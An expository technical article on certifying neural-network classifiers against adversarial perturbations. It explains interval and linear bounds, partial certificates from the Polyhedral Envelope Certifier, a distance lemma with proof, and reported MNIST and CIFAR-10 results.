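# Certifying Part of an Adversarial Perturbation Ball

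## What a robustness certificate proves and what a failed one leaves unknown

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the usual example, an attacker alters the pixels of a picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier names a different object. Researchers have proposed many defences, but later attacks broke many of them, which led researchers to look for proofs. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the network's prediction on a given input, and a certifier is an algorithm that looks for such a proof.

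Certifiers often fail to certify the full set of allowed perturbations even though their calculations prove the prediction safe on a large part of it. Such a partial proof is easy to misread, but it can speed up the search for the largest perturbation size that a full proof can cover.

### The perturbation ball and the margin

A certificate needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Usually this statement fixes a norm, which measures the size of a change, and an adversarial budget ε, the largest size allowed. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original input. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε. In the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length, so a large change to one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others. With two input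 coordinates, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The same ε allows very different changes in the two norms. For a 784-pixel image, as in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 has corners at Euclidean distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original image.

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and the prediction holds while every margin is positive. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, formulates verification as minimising the margin over the ball for each rival and checking that the minimum is positive. A proof does not need the exact minimum, only a positive number that provably lies below it.

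A network small enough to work by hand makes the later steps concrete. It has one input x, whose original value is 0, and two hidden neurons that apply the function ReLU(y) = max(0, y). The correct class has the score 3 + ReLU(x − 1) and its only rival has the score ReLU(x + 1), so the margin is

g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

With a single input, the two norms are equal and the ball is the interval from −ε to ε. Below x = −1, both ReLUs output 0, so g equals 3. Between −1 and 1, only ReLU(x + 1) is active, so g(x) = 2 − x, which falls from 3 to 1. Above 1, both are active and the x terms cancel, so g stays at 1. The margin never drops below 1, so the network is robust at every ε. Its true robust radius, the distance from the input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, is infinite.

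### An attack that finds nothing is not a proof

An attack searches the ball for a counterexample, an input with a margin of zero or less. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used attack, follows the slope of the margin downhill and, after each step, moves the point back into the ball if it has left. A successful attack proves that the ball contains a counterexample, since anyone can run the network on the input it found, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose the constant 3 in the example were 1.5. The network would then err at every x above 0.5, yet a PGD attack that starts at x = −2, where the margin is flat, would stay there with a margin of 1.5. Practical attacks start from many points, which would find a counterexample in this one-dimensional case but may still miss one in 784 dimensions.

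*SoundnessBench* (2024) exploits this weakness to test whether certifiers are sound. Its 26 networks were trained to make wrong predictions at 206 chosen inputs and to stay correct and robust on most others, so that attacks would miss the planted errors. A certifier is sound if every "safe" verdict it returns is true, so one that returns "safe" for a ball with a planted counterexample is unsound. A certifier can be unsound in practice even when the underlying mathematics is right. Li and colleagues cite two groups who found that floating-point rounding errors made some exact verifiers unsound.

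A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A one-pass certifier computes bounds once over the whole ball, without splitting it. It is fast and, apart from rounding error, sound, but it can fail to certify a network that is robust. When a tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the verdict is "undecided".

### Why exact verification is hard

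Without ReLUs, a network would compute an affine function of its input, and verifying it would be a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time (*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, 2026). Each ReLU adds a case distinction, since it either passes its input on or outputs 0. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network affine again, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and a straightforward solver may have to work through all of them (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact solver by Katz and colleagues, delays the case distinctions as long as it can, but it could still need a few hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

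Deciding whether a counterexample exists is inherently hard. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the problem is NP-complete and repairs flaws in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. The problem is in NP because, given the state of every ReLU, a linear program can quickly check a claim that a counterexample exists. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "or", while 1 − x computes "not". The sum of the clause values reaches the number of clauses only if every clause holds. The encoding must also stop values between 0 and 1 from counting as solutions, a delicate step where the earlier proof went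 wrong. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Even approximating the robust radius is hard in the worst case. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, Weng and colleagues showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the running time of simple enumeration scales with the input dimension in a way that is close to the best possible.

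Typical cases are easier than the worst case. Reviewing results up to 2022, Li and colleagues estimated that complete verifiers could handle networks of about 100,000 neurons within minutes if their training favoured certification, and networks of about 10,000 neurons and six layers otherwise. For larger networks, or when speed matters, people use bounds.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an input coordinate with original value x starts with the interval [x − ε, x + ε]. A linear layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so its lower bound uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. A ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

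In the example at ε = 3, x lies in [−3, 3], so x + 1 lies in [−2, 4] and x − 1 in [−4, 2]. The two ReLU outputs therefore lie in [0, 4] and [0, 2]. These intervals give a lower bound of 3 − 4 + 0 = −1 on the margin, so the certifier cannot prove the network safe. But no input has a margin of −1, because that would need ReLU(x + 1) = 4, which happens only at x = 3, and ReLU(x − 1) = 0, which happens only at x ≤ 1. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they share the same x.

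### Linear bounds

A linear lower bound on the margin is a linear function of the input x that provably lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which computes such a bound by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below.

Take a ReLU whose input y lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU equals y throughout. If u ≤ 0, it equals 0. Neither case loses anything. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the method needs two lines:

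- The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its equation is u/(u − l) · (y − l).
- The lower line passes through the origin. CROWN gives it slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise.

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, and *Fastened CROWN* (2019) calls all these lines equally "tightest" because none lies above another over the whole interval. CROWN uses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU.

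To bound the margin from below, one substitutes the lower line for each ReLU with a positive weight and the upper line for each ReLU with a negative weight. At ε = 3 both neurons of the example are unstable. ReLU(x + 1) enters with weight −1 and has l = −2 and u = 4, so its upper line is (4/6)(x + 1 + 2) = (2/3)x + 2. ReLU(x − 1) enters with weight +1 and has l = −4 and u = 2. Since 2 < 4, its lower line is 0. Together,

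g(x) ≥ 3 − ((2/3)x + 2) + 0 = 1 − (2/3)x for every x in [−3, 3].

The minimum of a linear function on a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times a norm of its coefficients. That norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values for an ℓ∞ ball and their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball. Here the minimum is 1 − 3 × (2/3) = −1, at x = 3. Because this is negative, the certifier returns "undecided", even though the network is robust at every ε.

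| x | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| margin g(x) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| linear bound 1 − (2/3)x | 3 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

In a deeper network, the same substitution starts at the output and works back one layer at a time until only the input remains. The substitution needs the bounds l and u for every neuron it replaces, so the method bounds the earlier layers first. Zhang and colleagues certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

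### Three causes of a failed proof

The ball may contain a real counterexample. If the constant is 1.5 instead of 3, the linear bound becomes −0.5 − (2/3)x, whose minimum is −2.5. The one-pass certifier again returns "undecided", but this network does make an error inside the ball.

The bound may be loose, as it is in the original example. At x = 3 the upper line for ReLU(x + 1) is exact, and the whole error of 2 comes from putting 0 in place of ReLU(x − 1). A lower line of slope 2/3 for that neuron gives

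3 − ((2/3)x + 2) + (2/3)(x − 1) = 1/3,

which is positive everywhere, so the network is provably safe at ε = 3 after all. CROWN passes over this slope because it leaves an area of 6 between the line and the ReLU, where slope 0 leaves only 2. The best line for one neuron taken alone is not always the best line for the margin. Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. That gives ReLU(x − 1) a slope of 1/3 and a minimum of −1/3, closer but still a failure. Looseness is also common at realistic sizes. Li and colleagues report that even the tightest linear method that treats neurons one at a time usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

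A verifier may also run out of time. α,β-CROWN typically runs an attack first, then computes linear bounds in a single pass, and then splits the ball into smaller pieces and bounds each of them (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). If the user's time limit expires before the verifier reaches an answer, the result is inconclusive. Such a result depends on the hardware as well as the network. The organisers of the annual verifier competition therefore run every tool themselves on standard machines, under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

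*Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) shows how much the methods' results can differ for the same network. Liu and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and tested them at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They trained one network only on adversarial examples, and for the other they added a training term that rewards good linear bounds.

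| Share of test images | Adversarial examples only | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack succeeds | 4.75% | 1.29% |
| Exact solver gives no proof | 100.00% | 1.47% |
| Linear bounds give no proof | 91.91% | 4.61% |
| Interval bounds give no proof | 100.00% | 99.94% |

For the network with the extra term, the exact solver proved robustness on all but 1.47% of the images. Loose bounds therefore caused at least two thirds of the failures with linear bounds and nearly all the failures with interval bounds. For the other network, linear bounds proved about 8% of the images safe, so the exact solver's figure of 100% cannot be the true error rate. The solver most likely ran out of time, since Li and colleagues describe solvers of this type as still struggling with such networks even on MNIST. For the large majority of that network's images, the attack found no counterexample and no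 method proved robustness.

### What a yes-or-no verdict hides

A one-pass certifier that reports only success or failure gives the same result for a network with a counterexample and for a robust network with a loose bound. It also discards information it has already computed. The bound 1 − (2/3)x lies below the margin everywhere in [−3, 3] and is positive for every x below 1.5. The margin is therefore positive on [−3, 1.5), so the failed run proves that the prediction is constant there.

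That stretch is a certified subset, the part of the perturbation ball where the certifier has proved the prediction constant. The proof is called a partial certificate. The subset's coverage, its share of the ball's volume, is 4.5/6, or 75%. Interval bounds reached the same minimum of −1 but give no partial certificate, because they produce a single number that does not depend on x. The linear bound holds only inside the ball for which the certifier computed l and u. At x = −4, outside that ball, its value is about 3.67, above the true margin of 3.

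Liu and colleagues criticised earlier certifiers for this all-or-nothing output and used the linear bound to recover a certified radius, the radius of the largest ball around the original input that the certifier has proved safe. A certified radius can never exceed the true robust radius, which depends only on the network. The largest certifiable budget, the largest ε that a given certifier can prove safe, also depends on the certifier. In the example, this budget is below 3 with CROWN's lines, while the true robust radius is infinite.

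A partial certificate proves robustness at ε only when combined with a proof for the rest of the ball, because an attacker can choose a perturbation from the unproved part. In the example, the unproved part, from 1.5 to 3, is harmless, but the certifier's output does not establish that. With the constant 1.5, the same calculation proves the prediction for everything below x = −0.75, which is 37.5% of the ball, but an attacker can pick x = 1. Even 99% coverage would not stop the attacker, because he does not choose the perturbation at random.

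## Getting a certified subset from one pass of linear bounds

Although the run at ε = 3 failed, it produced a linear bound that proves the prediction for every x below 1.5 in the ball. Liu and colleagues developed a general method for using such bounds, the Polyhedral Envelope Certifier (PEC), first posted in 2019. PEC takes the linear bounds that a one-pass certifier has already computed, finds the region where they are positive, and returns the largest ball around the original input that fits inside it. It needs no second pass through the network and works with any certifier that produces linear bounds.

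### The procedure

For a classifier with K classes, PEC has four steps.

1. Choose a norm and a budget ε, and compute one linear lower bound on the margin for each of the K − 1 rival classes. The bound for rival i has the form U_i x′ + p_i, where x′ is a perturbed input, U_i holds one coefficient per input coordinate, and p_i is a constant.
2. For each rival, take the half-space where U_i x′ + p_i ≥ 0. Its edge is a hyperplane, which is a single point for a one-dimensional input and a straight line for a two-dimensional one. Rival i cannot overtake the correct class in the part of the ball that lies inside this half-space.
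3. Intersect all the half-spaces with the ball. The result is the certified subset.
4. Measure the distance d_i from the original input to each hyperplane, in the norm of the ball. Call the smallest of these distances d, and report min(ε, d) as the certified radius.

On a hyperplane the bound equals 0, so two classes could tie. The proof therefore covers only the points where every bound is positive.

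The certifier first bounds the difference between the correct class's score and a rival class's score, rather than bounding each score separately. It subtracts the rival's output weights from the correct class's before computing the bounds, so whatever the two scores have in common cancels out.

Suppose there are two input coordinates and one rival, the original input is (0, 0), ε is 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the linear bound is 1 − x₁ − x₂. The ball is a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. The hyperplane is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cuts off the upper right corner, and the bound proves the prediction everywhere else in the square. The point on the line nearest to the original input is (0.5, 0.5), so the certified radius is 0.5.

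After computing the linear bounds, PEC needs only one division per rival class. Liu and colleagues compared running times on a convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. For an ℓ∞ budget, the whole test set took 217.5 seconds with CROWN alone and 219.2 seconds with PEC, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### The lemma and its proof

The distance in the fourth step has a closed form. Suppose the ball uses the ℓp norm, and let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is then the dual norm, the same norm of the coefficients that gives the minimum of a linear function over the ball. For an ℓ1 ball it is the largest absolute value. (The constant p_i has nothing to do with the p of the norm.)

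**Lemma.** For every rival i, let U_i x′ + p_i lie at or below the margin over i at every x′ within distance ε of the original input x. Define

d_i = max(0, (U_i x + p_i) / ‖U_i‖_q)

and let d be the smallest d_i. Then the network makes the same prediction at every input whose distance from x is less than min(ε, d).

**Proof.** Take any input x + Δ in the ball at which some rival i ties with the correct class or beats it. The margin over i is at most 0 there, and the linear bound lies at or below the margin, so

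U_i (x + Δ) + p_i ≤ 0, which means U_i Δ ≤ −(U_i x + p_i).

Hölder's inequality limits how negative the left side can be: U_i Δ ≥ −‖U_i‖_q ‖Δ‖_p. In the ℓ∞ case this is plain arithmetic, because if no coordinate changes by more than t, a weighted sum of the changes cannot exceed t times the sum of the absolute weights. Combining the two inequalities gives

‖Δ‖_p ≥ (U_i x + p_i) / ‖U_i‖_q.

If the right side is negative, then d_i = 0 and the inequality ‖Δ‖_p ≥ d_i is trivial. In every case, an error inside the ball lies at distance d_i or more, and so at distance d or more. Any error outside the ball lies farther away than ε. No error can therefore be closer than min(ε, d). ∎

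In the two-dimensional case, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the ℓ∞ norm, as before. For an ℓ2 ball and the same bound, it gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. If a bound's coefficients are all 0, the bound is constant. A positive constant rules out the bound's rival in the entire ball, and d_i counts as infinite.

The lemma also relates PEC to a yes-or-no certifier, which succeeds if the minimum of every linear bound over the ball, U_i x + p_i − ε‖U_i‖_q, is positive. Dividing by ‖U_i‖_q turns this condition into ε < d_i. PEC therefore certifies the full ball exactly when Fast-Lin or CROWN does with the same lines, and differs from them only when they fail.

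The cap at ε is needed because the linear bounds hold only inside the ball. Suppose the running example had a third hidden neuron that subtracts 10 · ReLU(x − 1.2) from the margin. At ε = 1 this neuron is inactive throughout the ball, so the certifier still obtains the bound 2 − x and the distance d = 2. But at x = 1.4, which is within distance 2, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1 and the network misclassifies the input, so the certifier can safely report only a radius of 1.

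Two earlier certificates have the same form. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) divides the margin at the original input by the margin's steepest possible slope in a ball of radius R, and caps the result at R. For a linear classifier the slope is constant, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear around the input until some neuron changes state. Its certificate is the distance to the nearest change of state or to the decision boundary, whichever is smaller. In the running example, the first neuron switches off at x = −1 and the second switches on at x = 1, while the line 2 − x reaches 0 at x = 2, so this certificate gives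 a radius of 1.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these linear regions are too small to give meaningful guarantees for normally trained networks, and Liu and colleagues found the resulting radii trivial even for robust networks. PEC replaces the exact calculation with a lower bound that stays valid when neurons change state, so it can certify a ball that spans many linear regions.

### Why the certified subset is larger than the reported ball

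The nearest hyperplane limits the reported ball in every direction, but it limits the certified subset only on the side where that hyperplane lies. In the two-dimensional case, the certified subset fills 87.5% of the square, while the ball of radius 0.5 fills 25%.

The difference grows quickly with the number of coordinates. In 784 dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.9ε has 0.9⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻³⁶ of the volume of the ball of radius ε. But a half-space that contains the centre x of a ball contains at least half of the ball's volume, because for every point x + Δ of the ball outside the half-space, the mirror image x − Δ lies inside it. So with a single rival, any positive certified radius implies that at least half the ball is certified. With several rivals, the excluded parts can add up to more than half.

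PEC can also report a radius of 0 when the linear bound certifies part of the ball. With the constant 1.5 in place of 3, the linear bound at ε = 3 is negative at the original input, so PEC reports 0. The bound still certifies everything in the ball below x = −0.75, but this subset does not contain the original input.

The radius is still more useful against an attacker, because every perturbation smaller than the radius is guaranteed to fail. The certified subset determines how much of the ball is left to certify.

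### Correcting the distance for pixel limits

Images restrict the attacker in a way that the ball ignores. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can darken a pixel that is already black. The shortest route to a hyperplane may require exactly that, in which case d_i is smaller than it needs to be. The corrected distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the linear bound down to 0 and keeps every pixel within its limits. Liu and colleagues compute it with a greedy algorithm:

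1. Find the smallest perturbation that reaches the hyperplane when there are no limits. In the ℓ∞ norm, it changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the bound. In the ℓ2 norm, it changes each pixel in proportion to its coefficient.
2. Wherever this pushes a pixel past its limit, set the pixel to the limit and leave it there.
3. Recompute the smallest change to the remaining pixels that makes up the shortfall.
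4. Repeat the second and third steps until every pixel is within its limits.

In the earlier example with the bound 1 − x₁ − x₂, suppose the first coordinate can rise by only 0.2 and the second by 0.9. The first step raises both by 0.5, which is too much for the first coordinate. The algorithm limits that change to 0.2, so the second coordinate must rise by 0.8 to reach the line. The corrected distance is 0.8 instead of 0.5, with no change to the linear bound.

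Permanently fixing a pixel at its limit is safe because each round moves the remaining free pixels farther, never back. A pixel that has reached its limit would therefore also be at its limit in the final answer.

For the same reason, a user can stop the algorithm early and still have a valid guarantee. At any stage, the fixed pixels already have their final values, while the others can still move without limits. Removing limits cannot increase the shortest distance, so the early result is a lower bound on the true constrained distance. In the small example, stopping at once would return 0.5, which understates the safe radius but is still valid. Liu and colleagues call the early result an upper bound, but their conclusion that the guarantee stays valid requires a lower bound, because an overestimate could include a counterexample.

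In their experiments the algorithm usually finished within five rounds, and a limit of 20 was always enough. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the same calculation for the opposite purpose, to find a nearby input that the network gets wrong. If no permitted image reaches the hyperplane, the attack moves to the corner of the permitted range closest to it. For a certifier this case is the best outcome, because the linear bound is then positive at every permitted image in the ball and that rival can be left out of the minimum.

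### How the certified radius rises and falls with the budget

A larger budget gives PEC a larger region to work with but looser bounds inside it. The running example shows both effects in a formula. Up to ε = 1, neither hidden neuron changes state, the linear bound is the margin 2 − x itself, and d = 2. Above ε = 1, both neurons are unstable. The input of ReLU(x + 1) ranges from l = 1 − ε to u = 1 + ε, so its upper line is (1 + ε)(x + ε)/(2ε). The input of ReLU(x − 1) reaches farther below 0 than above it, so CROWN uses the lower line 0. This gives

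g(x) ≥ 3 − (1 + ε)(x + ε)/(2ε) = (5 − ε)/2 − ((1 + ε)/(2ε)) x.

Dividing the value at x = 0 by the size of the slope gives the distance to the point where the bound reaches 0:

d(ε) = ε(5 − ε)/(1 + ε) for ε between 1 and 5.

Beyond ε = 5 the bound is negative at the original input, and d is 0.

| ε | linear bound | d | certified radius | certified subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − x | 2 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
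| 2 | 3/2 − (3/4)x | 2 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 − (2/3)x | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/2 − (5/8)x | 0.8 | 0.8 | −4 to 0.8 |
| 5 | −(3/5)x | 0 | 0 | −5 to 0 |

Up to ε = 2, the hyperplane lies outside the ball or just touches it, so the certified radius equals ε. Past ε = 2, the hyperplane cuts into the ball and the radius equals d, which shrinks as the bound gets looser. Liu and colleagues call these the two phases and plot the same rise and fall for a randomly chosen MNIST image. A yes-or-no certifier gives the same radius as PEC in the first phase and 0 in the second. The radius peaks at the largest budget that the certifier can prove, and a non-zero radius from the second phase narrows the search for that budget.

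Liu and colleagues state that d always falls as ε grows, whatever the method of linearisation, but in the example d rises from 2 to 2.10 between ε = 1 and about 1.45, because the linear bound flattens faster than its value at the centre drops. This does not reduce the certified radius, since ε is smaller than d there, and the lemma holds whether or not d is monotone.

The shape of the second phase depends on the lines. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the distance in the example is (1 + 4ε − ε²)/2. This gives a certified radius of 2 at ε = 3, compared with 1.5 for CROWN's lines, but only 0.5 at ε = 4, compared with CROWN's 0.8. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues used parallel lines in their implementation because a shared slope saves memory.

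Not every method has a second phase in this example. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires a differentiable network, but Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip method computes similar slope limits for ReLU networks. The example's margin never changes faster than x and equals 2 at the original input, so Fast-Lip certifies a radius of 2 at every budget of 2 or more. On real networks, slope limits are often looser than linear bounds. Weng and colleagues compared the two on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, using the ℓ∞ norm. The average certified radius was 0.025 with Fast-Lip and 0.031 with Fast-Lin for two layers, and 0.012 and 0.022 respectively for three.

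### Average radii from a single pass

Liu and colleagues compared PEC with Fast-Lin on networks trained in different ways, using one pass per image and a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The fully connected network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. KW is Wong and Kolter's method of training a network on its own linear bounds.

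| Network and training | Budget ε | Average radius, Fast-Lin | Average radius, PEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary | 0.1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0099 |
| MNIST, fully connected, interval bounds | 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0705 |
| MNIST, fully connected, KW | 0.1 | 0.0871 | 0.0928 |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.0189 |
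| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |

For Fast-Lin, each image counts as either ε or 0, so the average is the budget times the share of images it proves robust. On the adversarially trained fully connected network, that share is 2.06%, which gives an average of 0.0021. PEC's average is nearly five times as high, at 0.0099. Among the images that Fast-Lin doesn't prove robust, PEC's average is only about 0.008, less than a tenth of the budget.

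PEC helps most where the linear bounds are loose but still positive at the original image, as with the network trained on interval bounds. Fast-Lin certifies only about 13% of that network's images at the full budget, and on the others PEC certifies about two thirds of the budget on average. With ordinary training, the bounds are so loose that PEC certifies nothing either. With KW training, most images already have a full proof, so PEC can add little.

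On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 2/255, Liu and colleagues report that 10–20% of the test images get no certificate from Fast-Lin but a non-zero radius from PEC. This count does not measure the size of those radii, and the small differences between the averages suggest that many of them are small.

A fixed budget also favours PEC in this comparison. In the running example, a yes-or-no certifier with CROWN's lines scores 0 at ε = 3, but it would certify any budget below 2, which is more than the 1.5 that PEC recovers from the failed run. PEC's advantage is that it gives a usable radius from a single pass at a badly chosen budget. The measurements also come from small networks, and Liu and colleagues warn that linear bounds inevitably get looser as networks get deeper.

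### Using the distance as a training penalty

Since d is an explicit function of the network's weights, training can increase it. Polyhedral Envelope Regularization (PER), the training term behind the well-certified MNIST network discussed earlier, starts from the signed distance d̃_i. Without pixel limits, this is (U_i x + p_i)/‖U_i‖_q, with no cut-off at 0. A negative value means that the original input lies on the wrong side of the hyperplane, and it still tells the training algorithm which way to move the weights, where a plain 0 would not. With the signed distances sorted from smallest to largest, d̃₁ ≤ d̃₂ ≤ …, the penalty for one image is

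PER = γ · Σ max(0, 1 − d̃_k/α), summed over k = 1, …, T.

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, T is the number of nearest hyperplanes included (four in the experiments), and α is the distance beyond which a hyperplane is ignored, typically 1.5 times the budget. An image whose hyperplanes are all farther away than α adds nothing to the penalty, so training can improve ordinary accuracy instead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network trained with PER and adversarial examples misclassified 26.66% of the unperturbed test images, compared with 39.27% for KW. An exact solver could not certify 47.87% of the images for the first network and 48.00% for the second.

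### Later uses of the same half-spaces

Other researchers have used these half-spaces without reducing them to a radius. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) presents LayerCert, which divides the ball into regions according to which neurons are active. It uses linear lower bounds from Fast-Lin or CROWN to discard regions that cannot contain a decision boundary.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) treats the polytope as the result. The preimage of an output set is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. If the output set contains the outputs that give the correct class the highest score, the points of a box-shaped input region where all the linear bounds are non-negative form a polytope inside the preimage. For an ℓ∞ ball, that polytope is PEC's certified subset, up to ties. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues,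 2024) extends the method to a wider framework that also computes sets that contain the preimage.

In both preimage methods, an optimiser adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to maximise the polytope's volume, whereas the objective in PEC is distance. In the running example at ε = 3, if the lower line of ReLU(x − 1) has slope s, the linear bound becomes (1 − s) − (2/3 − s)x. This bound reaches 0 at x = 1.5 when s = 0, at x = 2 when s = 1/3, and at the edge of the ball, x = 3, when s = 1/2. Any slope strictly between 1/2 and 3/4 proves the whole ball. An optimiser that enlarges the partial certificate would therefore find the full proof that CROWN's fixed rule missed.

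Complete verification also uses the half-spaces. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifiers which split the input region usually use the final linear bounds only to decide whether a piece needs further splitting. Their method also uses these bounds to remove the proved part of a piece. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verifier competition.

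## What other certifiers return when the whole ball cannot be proved

PEC returns a radius when a run would otherwise have ended in "undecided". Not all other certifiers return one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust networks, distinguishes verifiers from certification methods. A verifier takes a network, an input and a budget ε, and either determines whether the network is robust within ε of that input or returns "unknown". A certification method takes only the network and the input, and returns a radius that it has proved safe.

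### Linear bounds reduced to one number

CROWN loses its partial proof when Zhang and colleagues replace the linear bound with its minimum over the ball. In the running example at ε = 3, that minimum is −1, and only its sign decides the verdict. Fast-Lin also keeps only the minimum. Its parallel lines give the bound 2/3 − x/3, which proves the prediction for x from −3 up to 2, even though the run fails to certify the whole ball.

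Weng and colleagues get a radius from Fast-Lin by running it at many values of ε in a binary search and returning the largest one that succeeds. They use a failed run only to move the search to a smaller ε.

Wong and Kolter derive the bound used in KW training differently. They relax the verification problem to a linear program and work with its dual, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Weng and colleagues point out that, for one choice of dual solution, KW and Fast-Lin compute their neuron bounds by the same procedure. KW's calculation therefore contains the same linear functions as Fast-Lin's, and a user who keeps them can recover the same certified subset.

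The recovery also works for networks without ReLUs. CROWN can bound sigmoid, tanh and arctan activations between straight lines, which again gives a half-space for each rival class. Zhang and colleagues also allow quadratic bounds on neurons. With these bounds, the edge of the certified subset can be curved, and PEC's distance formula no longer applies.

### Interval bounds leave no safe part

The interval run at ε = 3 also ends with −1, but that number doesn't come from a function of x, so the run can't identify any part of the ball as safe.

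Intervals sometimes prove whole balls as well as CROWN's lines do. In the running example, the interval bound on the margin is 2 − ε, so intervals prove every budget below 2, as CROWN's lines do. The two methods differ only at budgets of 2 or more, where neither proves the whole ball.

The interval run gives valid lower and upper bounds on every neuron's input, and CROWN's substitution accepts any such bounds. One backward pass from the output to the input then gives a linear bound. In the running example, the intervals for the two hidden neurons are the same ones CROWN uses, so this pass gives 1 − (2/3)x and the same certified subset. In deeper networks, intervals are usually looser than CROWN's own neuron bounds, so the subset would be smaller. The advantage of using intervals is speed. For a network with l layers of w neurons, Li and colleagues give running times of order lw² for intervals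 and lw³ for linear bounds.

### A radius from the steepest slope

Lipschitz methods ask how fast the margin can change. Let g(x) be the margin at the original input, and let L(R) be a limit on the margin's rate of change within distance R of it. Then every perturbation Δ of size at most R satisfies

g(x + Δ) ≥ g(x) − L(R)‖Δ‖.

The right side is positive as long as ‖Δ‖ is smaller than g(x)/L(R). Since the inequality covers only perturbations up to size R, the safe radius is the smaller of R and g(x)/L(R). This holds for every R, so the best available radius is

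max over R > 0 of min(R, g(x)/L(R)).

A larger R raises the cap, but it can also bring steeper parts of the margin into the ball and so increase L(R).

Hein and Andriushchenko published this rule in 2017 and took the smallest result over all rival classes as the final radius. Their L(R) is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within distance R of x. Their proof integrates the gradient along the line segment from x to x + Δ and applies Hölder's inequality, which the proof of PEC's lemma also uses.

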